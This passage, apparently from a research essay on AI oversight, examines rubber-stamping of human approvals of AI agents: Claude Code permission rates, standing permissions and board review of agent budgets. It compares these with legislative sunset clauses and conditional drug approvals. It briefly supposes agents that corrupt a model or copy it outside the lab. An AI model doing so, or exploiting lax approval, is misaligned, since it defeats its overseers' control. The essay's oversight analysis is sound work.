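Using AI may also make people worse at reviewing its work. In a 2026 randomized experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The group with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the group without it. The experiment was small and covered a single short task, and experienced researchers may be less affected. But if the effect persists, a lab that automates its research will gradually have fewer people able to judge a request for more automation.

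### Permission requests in everyday use

Anthropic's data on ordinary use are observational, so differences between users who work in different ways may come from the kinds of people and tasks in each group. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports an earlier figure of 93%. Because most requests are for safe, routine commands, these rates are much weaker evidence of inattention than the experiment with planted commands.

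More experienced users also let Claude run with full automatic approval more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions do so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Anthropic describes this as a "steady accumulation of trust". But The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), a repost of the study, notes that manual approval is the default, so part of the rise may come from users discovering a setting they already wanted. People who dislike constant interruptions may also either change the setting or stop using the product, which would leave fewer manual approvers among long-term users.

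Experienced users interrupt Claude during its work more often than beginners do, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, according to jc-aiwiki, an unsigned summary of the study. They seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That may be a sensible use of limited attention, provided that errors are visible and there is time to stop them. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier.

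Many users have gone further and given standing permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a request for approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. These users probably made their decisions to avoid interruptions. A rule written for one harmless task also stays in force for later tasks and later models, which would be less of a problem if the rules expired.

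Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another design rather than because it is dangerous. Still, the 39% rate suggests that people read plans and that approving them has not become automatic.

On 14 August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm, and users who chose the automated check may have been doing different work. Together with the experiment, though, these figures make a fairly good case for no longer asking people to approve routine commands. The company still recommends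 that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### A few large decisions a year

A board that decides four requests a year will not suffer the kind of fatigue that Anthropic measured. Its members can spend days on each request, call in the engineers and ask for another test. If only one member has read the safety results, that member can tell the rest. None of the experiments above tested such a board, and it could do considerably better than a tired developer.

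Board approval could also fail for reasons that the experiments barely tested. The students in Staw's study faced no pressure from a chief executive or from a competitor about to release a model. Board members may have approved the same agents before, and their company may have planned its year around the larger budget. If agents also wrote the file, the members are still reviewing AI output, but in one long document instead of hundreds of short requests. They also get little practice and slower feedback than a developer, who may see the damage from a bad command within a minute of approving it.

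Frequent small approvals therefore probably fail because the approver misses the danger, while rare large ones may fail because a board notices it and approves anyway. Researchers could test this by giving panels of experienced managers a planted request that includes a failed safety test, telling half of the panels that a product launch depends on the answer, and asking those who approved what the evidence contained. If approvals rise under pressure and the members who approved can describe the failed test, inattention was not the cause. If they cannot describe it, the board is overlooking danger in large decisions as the developers did in small ones.

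The remedies would also differ. Automated screening and fewer requests help someone who isn't reading the file, but not a board that has read it and feels unable to refuse. Such a board needs members whose pay and position don't depend on what they decide. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in approvals from 30% to 60% would take about 42 panels in each group. No lab could run that test on its own board, but several labs or a public institute could run it with outside panels.

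## How often sunset clauses make legislatures reconsider laws

Legislatures have attached sunset clauses to laws, powers and agencies for decades, so there is a long record of what people do when the end date arrives. In *Federal Sunset Proposals*, McMurtry (2002) writes that a sunset law usually has two parts, a threat of termination that forces lawmakers to act and a framework for reviewing past performance before they vote. American states included both parts in their reviews of agencies, but many of the best-known national sunsets include little beyond an end date.

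### Colorado's law and its spread

Early supporters of sunset laws hoped they would make agencies justify their existence. In the 1930s William O. Douglas, then head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, advised President Roosevelt to abolish every agency within ten years of its creation, before the industry it regulated could capture it. Roosevelt laughed and did nothing. The Colorado chapter of Common Cause, a campaign group, took up the idea in the 1970s after struggling to reform the state's regulators, and in 1976 Colorado passed the first state sunset law. Medical and health groups had united to oppose it, according to an index of newspaper reports at the Denver Public Library.

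By 1982, 36 states had sunset laws, but by 1990 twelve had stopped using theirs. McMurtry lists the reasons: the reviews took too much time and money, interest groups lobbied hard, few citizens took part, and fewer agencies were abolished than expected. South Carolina closed its programme in 1998 after finding that reviews cost far more than they brought in, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006). In 2002 McMurtry counted at least 18 states with active sunset laws and at least 13 that had repealed, suspended or abandoned theirs. Six more were hard to classify, mostly because they had replaced the sunset with another kind of review.

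Lobbying over sunset reviews was lopsided from the start. *The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982), a Common Cause report, surveyed the officials who ran the reviews. In 70% of the states, the average public hearing drew 25 people or fewer, and a third of respondents heard only from the licensed professions that the agencies regulated. When legislators rejected a reviewer's recommendation, the usual reason was pressure from a professional association. A lab's renewal meeting would probably be just as lopsided, since the teams that use a permission care about it far more than anyone else in the company.

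### Few agencies end, but many change

State legislatures reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies between 1976 and 1981. Stephens reports that they terminated almost one in five, modified one in three, and recreated fewer than half with little or no change. Common Cause had promoted sunset reviews and the respondents ran them, so both had an interest in good results, but terminations are fairly easy to count.

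Texas has the best-documented programme. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews since 1977. The legislature abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7% of the number of reviews) and abolished another 54 (9%) while merging them or moving their functions elsewhere. About five reviews in six therefore left the agency in place. Lawmakers still often alter the agencies they keep, and 80% of the commission's recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law.

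The amount of work done before the vote is better evidence of rigour than the 80% figure, because ten of the commission's twelve members are legislators, who presumably avoid recommending what their colleagues would vote down. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the procedure. Each agency first writes a self-evaluation. The commission's permanent staff then investigate, take confidential comments from the public and publish a report with recommendations. The commission holds a public hearing on the report and votes at a second meeting. The legislature considers a bill on that agency only after these steps. In the current cycle, staff work and hearings run from September 2025 to January 2027, and the legislature votes in the following months. An agency normally goes through this once every 12 years.

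The threat of termination is credible because the legislature sometimes carries it out. In 2025 the reviewers found that the Texas Lottery Commission had been passive in critical functions, and the legislature abolished it by declining to pass its sunset bill. The lottery continued because lawmakers passed a separate bill moving it to the state's licensing department. An abolished agency may keep operating for up to a year, so a missed vote does not shut it down immediately.

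Reviews may become less productive when they are repeated. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, published by the Archbridge Institute, is Ryan Quandt's summary of a study he did with Tanner Jones using about 60 years of state data. They associate adopting sunset laws with an estimated 27% rise in output per person within ten years. This is far too large to be a believable effect of reviewing state agencies, and it shrinks when they exclude poorly matched states. Their explanation for why the gains fade after about five years is more useful. They argue that the first reviews remove a backlog of weak agencies and the survivors learn how to pass. The drop from one termination in five in the early survey to one in 14 in Texas fits that account, although the two figures cover different sets of states.

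A credible threat can also give politicians leverage. In 2009 the sunset bill for the Texas transport department failed, and the legislature needed a special session to keep the department open, according to the Texas Comptroller. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, used the need to renew the state medical board to force a special session on unrelated bills, including one on who could use which public toilets. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that interest groups use sunset bills to enlarge government because the bills must pass.

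### Renewal under a deadline

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave investigators new surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act and set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006, after two short extensions, Congress added some safeguards and made 14 of the provisions permanent. It kept expiry dates for the other two, which covered roving wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and, under Section 215, government access to business records. Congress repeatedly renewed these two provisions, together with a related power from 2004. The May 2011 renewal changed only the expiry date.

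In June 2015, four years after renewing Section 215, Congress let it lapse for about two days, then passed a law that ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Edward Snowden's leaks had revealed that collection to the public in 2013, and in 2014 a federal privacy board reported that it could find no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Senator Ron Wyden had warned in 2011 that the government was interpreting the law in secret, but could not say how. The deadline forced a vote both times, but only in 2015 did lawmakers and the public know how the government was using the law. If the hypothetical lab's approver sees only how many GPU-hours its agents have used, and not what they did with them, the approver could renew the agents' authorization uninformed, as Congress renewed Section 215 in 2011.

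The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week in March 2020 and promised the House of Commons a vote every six months on the Act's temporary powers. Members approved the powers by 330 to 24 in September 2020, after a 90-minute debate, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a recorded vote in October 2021. Each vote covered all the temporary powers together, so a member who objected to detaining potentially infectious people could not vote against that power without also voting against the help for hospitals. By the first vote, prosecutors had reviewed the charges brought under the detention powers and found every one of them wrong, yet the Commons renewed those powers twice.

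The votes may still have had some effect. In March 2021 ministers announced they would end 12 of the Act's provisions early, perhaps partly to make the renewal easier to defend, much as a research team might cut down a request before filing it. Most of the remaining temporary powers ended in March 2022, when the Act reached a two-year limit.

Lawmakers sometimes choose an end date for reasons unrelated to review. In 2017 Republicans in Congress cut taxes using a budget procedure that required only a simple majority in the Senate. The procedure did not allow the bill to add to the deficit beyond ten years, so they set most of the cuts for individuals to expire after 2025. Letting the cuts expire would have raised taxes for most households, and in July 2025 Congress made most of them permanent. Senate Republicans measured the cost against a forecast that assumed the cuts would continue, which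 made extending them look almost free. A lab could make the same mistake by comparing a renewed budget of 100,000 GPU-hours with last quarter's 100,000, rather than with the 10,000 it would have without renewal.

Legislatures often remove the end date when they renew a law. Congress did this with the 14 PATRIOT Act provisions and the tax cuts. Colorado legislators can do it with advisory committees, which may continue indefinitely after their first review, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Sunset Process*. An approver with the same power over a default-off authorization could remove its main feature at the first renewal.

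### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the most instructive current case. It lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also collect messages between those targets and Americans, and the FBI can search those messages without a warrant. Critics have tried to change that at each renewal.

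Supporters of tighter limits on the FBI's searches for Americans' data under Section 702 had some success when the law came up for renewal in 2024. The House of Representatives voted separately on requiring a warrant for these searches, and the proposal failed on a 212–212 tie. Congress then extended Section 702 for two years and wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for the searches into law. The number of searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI had already adopted the procedures before the 2024 vote, so the vote doesn't explain the whole drop, but the approaching expiry date had given the bureau a good reason to improve its record.

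The extension ran out in April 2026. *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* reports that House Republican holdouts and Democrats voted down both an 18-month renewal without changes and a five-year renewal with some changes. Congress put off the deadline by ten days. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the House then passed a three-year bill, which the Senate declined to take up, and that on 30 April both chambers agreed to a further six-week extension.

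In June the talks collapsed over other matters. President Trump announced that Bill Pulte, a housing official, would become acting head of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to support any extension while Pulte held the post. Trump also refused any extension unless Congress passed an election bill with it, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash* (2026). On 11 June the House failed to pass a short extension and left for recess. Section 702 lapsed the next day.

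The surveillance did not stop, and the agencies can continue it until 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse. A special court had approved the programme for a year in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain in force until they expire. Before the deadline, supporters of renewal had warned that collection would "go dark". The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* calls this a myth meant to push members into accepting a bill without reforms.

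The nine months let legislators vote without panic, and opponents can hold out for reforms without anyone blaming them for a sudden loss of intelligence. But for most of that time, the end date has little effect on the agencies. An AI lab would face the same choice about experiments still running when an authorization ends. If every run that began before 31 March may finish, research teams can start many on 30 March. The lab could avoid this by giving existing runs only the few days needed to stop them safely.

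Supporters tried again in November, when Senator Mike Rounds proposed renewing Section 702 by attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Democrats had just won both chambers in the midterm elections. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the programme, wanted Congress to act before the new members arrived because, he said, "it's going to be a very different 702" that passes next year. More than 25 civil society groups opposed using the defence bill. Wyden told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that real reform had never felt so close. As of mid-November, Congress had not settled whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

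### Chosen and accidental lapses

A lapse is chosen when the people who can renew a law consider renewing it and decide not to. It is accidental when most of them want some version of the law to continue but miss the deadline or cannot agree on terms. Only a chosen lapse is evidence that anyone judged the law not worth keeping.

| What lapsed | When | Immediate cause | Kind | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
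| US ban on assault weapons | September 2004 | House leaders held no vote | Chosen, by a few leaders | Congress did not renew it |
| Canada's preventive arrests and investigative hearings | March 2007 | The House of Commons voted against renewal | Chosen, by vote | Parliament restored both in 2013 |
| Section 215 and two related US powers | March 2020 | The House, Senate and president could not agree | Accidental | Congress did not renew them in the years that followed |
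| US cyber information-sharing law | September 2025 | The federal government shut down | Accidental | Congress renewed it after six weeks, then let it lapse again |
| Section 702 | June 2026 | Disputes over reforms, an appointment and an election bill | Accidental | Surveillance continues under existing orders |

Canada's decision to let two anti-terrorism powers lapse is the clearest case of a legislature changing its mind. In 2001 Parliament let police arrest people to prevent a terrorist act and let judges compel testimony at investigative hearings. The powers would expire after five years unless both chambers voted to extend them. Two parliamentary committees studied the powers and recommended an extension. Police had never made a preventive arrest, and prosecutors had sought only one investigative hearing, which never took place. In February 2007 the Commons rejected the extension by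 159 votes to 124. Most Liberals voted against it, although a Liberal government had introduced the powers. Party rivalry played a part, but lawmakers had evidence about the two powers and voted on those alone.

The American ban on assault weapons expired with much less deliberation. The Senate voted 52 to 47 in March 2004 to add a ten-year renewal to another bill, then rejected the whole bill. President Bush had said he would sign a renewal, but House leaders never brought one to the floor. A study for the Justice Department that year had concluded that renewing the ban would probably have at most a small effect on gun violence. Nothing suggests that this finding led Congress to let the ban expire. An AI company's temporary limit on agent budgets could lapse the same way if one executive leaves it off the agenda.

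Section 215 lapsed in March 2020 although both chambers wanted to keep it in some form. The House passed a renewal that month. In May the Senate passed its own version by 80 to 16, after a proposal to require a warrant for internet browsing records fell one vote short. Trump then threatened a veto, House leaders cancelled their vote, and the chambers never reconciled their bills. The intelligence agencies had already shut down the phone-records programme that remained after 2015, so they could manage without the law more easily than ten years earlier.

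The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about hacking threats, had a ten-year sunset. It lapsed on 30 September 2025 when the government shut down, though Rand Paul, a Senate committee chairman, also opposed renewing it without changes. Congress revived it on 12 November 2025 until 30 January 2026, let it lapse again for several days, and then extended it to the end of September, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). That last renewal only changed the expiry date, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. In September 2026 the House passed a budget bill that moved the date again, to 11 December (Defense One, 2026).

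Congress faced four expiry dates for this law in about 14 months without substantively changing it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns that companies cannot tell whether they may rely on the law's protections or make long-term plans. A lab should record whether each permission ended because someone refused to renew it or because nobody got round to it.

### Learning or lobbying

Legal scholars disagree about whether temporary laws are a good idea. In 2007 Jacob Gersen argued that they let lawmakers who face a new and poorly understood risk act at once, see what happens and decide again with better information. He also saw that temporary laws give more influence to anyone who can block a bill, because supporters usually have to win over both chambers and the president to keep the law, whereas opponents of a permanent law have to do so to repeal it. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation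 in the States* similarly describes sunset reviews as a bargaining tool that legislatures use against governors.

Rebecca Kysar replied in 2011 that lawmakers should generally make laws to last. An expiry date creates another occasion for lobbying, and legislators can collect campaign money from the same industry every time its tax break is about to end. An expiry date also hides the true cost of a policy that everyone expects to continue. Congress, for example, created the American tax credit for research as a temporary measure in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015.

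Gersen and Kysar describe different conditions. Gersen's argument applies only when new information arrives before the deadline and somebody is willing to use it. Kysar's applies best when one group gains a lot from renewal and everyone else bears a small share of the cost, as with a tax break. The Texas record has examples of both. Staff reports do change agencies, but *Agency Heads Assessments of Sunset Review in Texas USA* (1997) suggests that agencies with more influence and stronger support among their constituents can resist change more easily. AI R&D automation also meets both conditions. A lab learns a great deal about its agents in six months, which favours an end date, but the benefits of renewal go to a small, well-informed group of researchers who can lobby the approver informally.

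Studies of counter-terrorism laws look at how thoroughly legislatures examined a power before renewing it. In 2013, John Ip compared sunset clauses in several countries' counter-terrorism laws and found a mixed record. Britain's control orders are a discouraging example. From 2005, ministers could impose curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects without a criminal trial, and Parliament had to renew the power every year. An independent reviewer published a report before each vote. Members could only accept or reject the whole power, and Parliament's human rights committee complained repeatedly that they had too little time to debate it. Parliament renewed it every year until 2011, when a new government replaced it after its own broader review.

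### What separated real reviews from ritual

When lawmakers did reconsider a power, they usually had most of four things: a permanent review staff, evidence about how the power had worked, a separate vote on it, and an organized opponent.

A 1992 survey of American states, cited by McMurtry, found that those satisfied with their sunset laws had committed enough staff for thorough reviews, shifted their focus from small licensing boards to major agencies, and stopped treating terminations as the goal. These were the states' own judgements of success, but the Texas timetable makes them plausible, since legislators would find it hard to produce a comparable report in the last weeks before a deadline.

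An evidence report seems necessary but is clearly not enough. Congress lacked the important facts about Section 215 in 2011, and its decision changed in 2015, when it had them. But British MPs had a report before every control-order vote and renewed the power anyway. A report may do the most good when lawmakers can vote on each power separately, so that they can act on one finding without rejecting everything else. Canada's House of Commons could reject two powers and keep the rest of the country's anti-terrorism law, but British MPs voting on the Coronavirus Act could not make that kind of choice. In the hypothetical lab, the approver should be able to renew the agents' larger budget but refuse to let them choose their own experiments.

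Refusing separate votes can also backfire on the people who want renewal. When House leaders allowed a vote on the warrant requirement in 2024, the requirement failed and the renewal passed. In 2026 they repeatedly brought up bills that members could not amend, and EPIC, which campaigns for privacy reforms, blames the lapse on that refusal in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). The quarrel over Pulte probably mattered at least as much in June, but the reformers had already helped defeat two bills in April.

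Organized opposition may be the most important of the four. Snowden's leaks gave privacy groups and their allies in both parties the facts they needed to fight the 2015 renewal. Congress faced no comparable movement when it changed only the date in the cyber information-sharing law. But these are prominent cases, not a random sample, and laws that are already controversial attract both opponents and investigations. The controversy might explain the deeper review even if the procedure had no effect.

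An AI lab has fewer people who will argue against renewal than a legislature does. Congress has members who built their careers on opposing surveillance, and outside groups supply them with arguments and track their votes. When a research team asks a company to renew its agents' budget, everyone who knows the details may work for the company and want the research to go faster. The lab can assign someone to argue against renewal, but that person will need access to the agents' records and assurance that winning the argument won't put their job at risk.

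## How often conditional drug approvals are withdrawn

Drug regulators face a decision much like the one in the hypothetical lab. They let a company sell a promising drug before the evidence is complete, on condition that it finishes the research, and some years later they decide whether the permission should continue. Regulators have granted hundreds of these permissions, and most come with a trial that should eventually give a fairly clear answer about the drug. Few legislative sunsets come with a comparable test. The United States and the European Union also chose different defaults, so comparing their records is a rough way to test whether an expiry date leads to more refusals.

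### Two kinds of early approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted accelerated approvals since 1992. To get one, a company must show that its drug improves a substitute measure that the FDA judges reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For cancer drugs, this measure is usually the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The drug then goes on sale, and the company must run a trial to confirm the benefit. If the trial succeeds, the FDA grants full approval. If it fails or never finishes, the accelerated approval continues until the company gives it up or the FDA withdraws it. Until the end of 2022, the FDA's drug centre had to propose a withdrawal and offer the company a hearing, where the two sides argued before an advisory committee. A presiding officer then wrote a report, and the commissioner decided whether to withdraw the approval.

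*Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006) sets out the EU's version, the conditional marketing authorization. A medicine qualifies if its benefits appear to outweigh its risks, it fills an unmet need, the company will probably be able to supply the missing data, and having the medicine now is worth the added uncertainty. The authorization lasts one year. The company applies for renewal at least six months before it ends and reports on the studies it still owes. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has 90 days to give its opinion, and the European Commission makes the final decision.

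This is the closest working example of a default-off authorization on a large scale, but the authorization lapses by itself only if the company fails to apply for renewal on time. Once the company has applied, the authorization stays valid until the Commission decides, however long that takes. This rule is meant to keep medicines on the market unless there is a public health reason to remove them.

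Suppose the lab copied this clause into its agents' authorization, which ends on 31 March. The research team would file its renewal request on time, and the agents would keep their 100,000 GPU-hours a week until the approver answered, however long that took. The authorization would work much like the American rule, even though it was nominally default-off.

### How many approvals end

The best-known American figures come from a 2024 study in *JAMA* by Ian Liu and colleagues, which followed 46 cancer approvals granted from 2013 to 2017, each for one use of a drug. RAPS (2024), the news service of a society for regulatory professionals, reports that 29 had become full approvals, ten had ended in withdrawal and seven were still pending after 6.3 years. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) covers approvals going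 back to the start of the programme. The other rows in the table come from *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, which covers all diseases; the European Medicines Agency's report on the first ten years of the EU scheme, *Conditional marketing authorisation*; and *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026).

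| Approvals | Status as of | Number | Became full approvals | Ended | Still pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, cancer, 2013–2017 | 2023 | 46 | 29 (63%) | 10 (22%) | 7 (15%) |
| US, cancer, 1992–2022 | August 2024 | 167 | 102 (61%) | 31 (19%) | 34 (20%) |
| US, all diseases, 1992–2021 | December 2021 | about 280 | 139 (50%) | 32 (12%) | the rest (38%) |
| EU, all diseases, 2006–2016 | June 2016 | 30 | 11 (37%) | 2 (7%) | 17 (57%) |
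| EU, cancer, 2017–2022 | March 2025 | 26 | 10 (38%) | 2 (8%) | 14 (54%) |

About one in five provisional approvals of cancer drugs in the United States has ended in withdrawal, although critics often say that such approvals almost never end. Newer counts are slightly lower. IntuitionLabs, a software firm that serves drug companies, found 125 cancer approvals with confirmed benefit and 56 pending in the FDA's database in 2026, and three withdrawals that spring and summer. Adding the 31 earlier withdrawals gives 34 out of about 215 approvals, or 16%.

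The critics are closer to the truth about Europe. *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence* argues that conditional authorizations should be reversible but barely are in practice. In the scheme's first ten years, only two were withdrawn, both for pandemic flu vaccines and both for commercial reasons rather than because the medicine had failed.

A drug can receive full approval without evidence that it helps patients. According to The Hospitalist, 20 of the 46 cancer approvals in Liu's study became full approvals after the drug was shown to lengthen or improve patients' lives. Nine others became full approvals without evidence of either. A company can sometimes confirm a result on one substitute measure with a result on another, such as the time before a tumour grows again. A lab could do the same if it renewed its agents' budget because they had passed more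 of the tests that originally earned them that budget.

### Why American withdrawals rose

Most American withdrawals are recent. Among approvals that had reached an outcome, Tibau and colleagues found that 6 of the 54 granted up to 2012 had been withdrawn, compared with 25 of the 79 granted in the following decade. Withdrawals also seem to come faster. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that the time to withdrawal in Liu's study fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. Part of that fall is an artefact, because by 2023 an approval from 2017 was too recent to have been withdrawn after ten years.

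The default did not change during this period, but the FDA's cancer office began looking for approvals whose confirming trials had failed. Mezher (2021), in *Industry-wide accelerated approval review yields four withdrawals*, reports that four large drug companies each gave up a cancer use within about three months during this review, all in consultation with the FDA. Cramer, Sørup and colleagues (2023), in *Withdrawn accelerated approvals for cancer indications in the USA*, found that 17 of the 23 cancer withdrawals up to April 2023 had come in the previous three years. Weaker evidence at approval may also have contributed. Tibau and colleagues found that the odds of withdrawal were more than four times as high when the first trial had shown little benefit.

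Nearly all of these withdrawals were voluntary, at least formally. Tibau and colleagues count only two of the 31 in which the company contested the withdrawal in a formal hearing or appeal: Avastin for breast cancer in 2011 and Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, in 2024. Makena, which is not a cancer drug, was a third such case. Fortune (2023) describes it as the first time the FDA forced an entire drug with this kind of approval off the market. In earlier cases, the makers withdrew their drugs after the FDA made clear that it intended to act.

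A company gives up an approval more readily when it has little to lose. At least 17 of the 31 entries in FDA's list *Withdrawn* are for one use of a drug that stayed on sale for others. Merck, for example, gave up two uses of Keytruda while continuing to sell it for many other cancers. A research team might likewise accept losing one permission without much argument if its agents kept their others.

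The FDA has also backed down from withdrawing a drug. In 2010 it proposed to withdraw midodrine, a treatment for low blood pressure on standing that it had approved in 1996, because the company had not confirmed the drug's benefit. Patients and doctors protested, and within weeks the FDA let it stay on sale.

### Avastin, Makena and Translarna

The FDA approved Avastin, with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel, for advanced breast cancer on 22 February 2008, although its advisers had voted 5 to 4 against. In the first trial, the combination had delayed tumour growth by about five and a half months without clearly lengthening patients' lives. Two further trials in 2009 found delays of only about one to three months, and again no clear gain in survival. In December 2010 the FDA proposed to end the approval. The maker, Genentech, demanded a hearing and asked to keep the approval while it ran another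 trial. Patients who believed the drug was keeping them alive pleaded for the approval to remain. The advisers voted 6 to 0 for withdrawal in June 2011, and the commissioner ended the approval on 18 November, 11 months after the proposal.

Doctors could still prescribe Avastin for breast cancer because it remained on sale for other cancers. A year's treatment cost about $88,000 and carried risks such as bleeding and heart failure. European regulators, who had given Avastin a full authorization, reviewed much the same evidence and continued to authorize its use with paclitaxel for breast cancer. So even people with no financial interest in the drug could reasonably disagree with the withdrawal.

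Makena took much longer to withdraw. The FDA approved it in 2011 to prevent premature birth, based on a trial with 463 women. In 2019, the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit. Because American women could already get Makena, few were willing to risk receiving a placebo, and more than three-quarters of the participants lived elsewhere. The company could therefore argue that the trial had tested the wrong women. By allowing early use, the FDA had made it harder to collect the evidence it needed to review the approval.

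In October 2019 the FDA's advisers voted 9 to 7 in favour of withdrawing Makena, a drug for preventing pre-term birth. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, and the company asked for a hearing. At that hearing, in October 2022, the advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. The FDA withdrew approval of Makena and its eight generic versions on 6 April 2023, two and a half years after the proposal (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). Some doctors and patient advocates had wanted to keep Makena because it was the only approved treatment for a condition that disproportionately affects Black women. While it stayed on the market, women who took it risked blood clots and depression for no demonstrated benefit. A government inspector estimated that public insurance had spent about $700 million on Makena since 2018.

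Translarna shows how the European default works when a company resists. The Commission authorized it on 31 July 2014 for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. A trial missed its main goal in 2015, but the committee advised renewal and asked for another trial. That trial also missed its main goal, in 2022. The Commission renewed the authorization each year between the two results.

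In September 2023 the EMA's committee advised against renewing Translarna's conditional approval for the first time. According to Muscular Dystrophy UK, the drug's maker, PTC Therapeutics, appealed, and the committee confirmed its advice in January 2024. The Commission then asked the committee to look at the data again, and it repeated its advice in June and October. The Commission refused renewal on 28 March 2025 because further research had not confirmed that the drug worked, according to the EMA's *Translarna*.

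The authorization remained valid past its end date, and Translarna stayed on sale for 18 months after the first negative advice, at a cost of more than €200,000 per patient a year. Even after the refusal, PTC Therapeutics' *Update to the Duchenne Community* (2025) told families that individual countries might still allow access, and Britain, which makes its own decisions, kept the drug available. The Commission's reluctance is easy to understand, since the company pointed to secondary results that looked better than the main ones and families had no good alternative. But the annual expiry date was supposed to make the Commission decide anyway.

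### What early access gained and what delay cost

Refusing every early approval would avoid these cases but would also keep good drugs from patients. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated both effects for 90 cancer uses that the FDA approved early between 2012 and 2020. About 179,000 people on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, received drugs for these uses before the FDA made a final decision on the approvals. Of these patients, 17% received a drug for a use whose approval was later withdrawn, and 45% received a drug that lengthened lives.

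Early access gained these patients about 76,000 years of life and cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. Three approvals produced 68% of the gain. If the FDA could have identified those three in advance, it could have refused most of the others with few years of life lost, but it approves drugs early because nobody yet knows which will succeed.

These figures give a value for H, the harm of refusing in the approval rule described earlier, which is clearly large for cancer drugs. The harm from a poor drug is also fairly contained, because it falls on the people who take the drug and doctors can stop prescribing it. Agents that corrupt a model or copy it outside the lab could do damage that continues after the lab withdraws their permission. Acceptable results from early drug approval are therefore weak support for approving agent autonomy on similar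 evidence.

A slow withdrawal may also do less harm than the dates suggest. A 2025 study of four cancer uses, reported by RAPS, found that doctors prescribed the drugs less after the confirming trials failed, though the formal withdrawals sometimes came much later. Doctors can read a published trial and have other treatments to offer. A lab's researchers are less likely to cut back on their agents without being required to, particularly if few of them have seen the report of the failed safety test.

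### The 2022 reform

In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirming trial be under way before it grants a drug accelerated approval, or within a set time afterwards. The same law lets the FDA withdraw an accelerated approval without the old formal hearing. The company still gets an explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal. The public can comment, and an advisory committee meets if the company requests it and no committee has already considered the issue. Companies must report on their trials every six months.

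The main argument for starting confirmatory trials early is speed. Tibau and colleagues found that approvals that ended in withdrawal had lasted a median of 3.8 years if a confirmatory trial was already running at approval, and 7.3 years if not. A running trial also avoids some of the trouble Makena had, because patients enroll before the drug is widely available. Similarly, in an AI lab, the approver would withhold the larger budget until the team had begun the evaluation that renewal depends on.

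The FDA shows some signs of using the first power. *Ongoing*, the FDA's list of pending cancer approvals, includes ten granted between January 2025 and May 2026. For six of them, the FDA's conditions name a trial already in progress, and for three more they require the company to "complete" one. That is nine out of ten, but even before the reform, three-quarters of the approvals that Tibau and colleagues studied had a confirming trial under way from the start. The increase may be due as much to the FDA's earlier encouragement as to the law.

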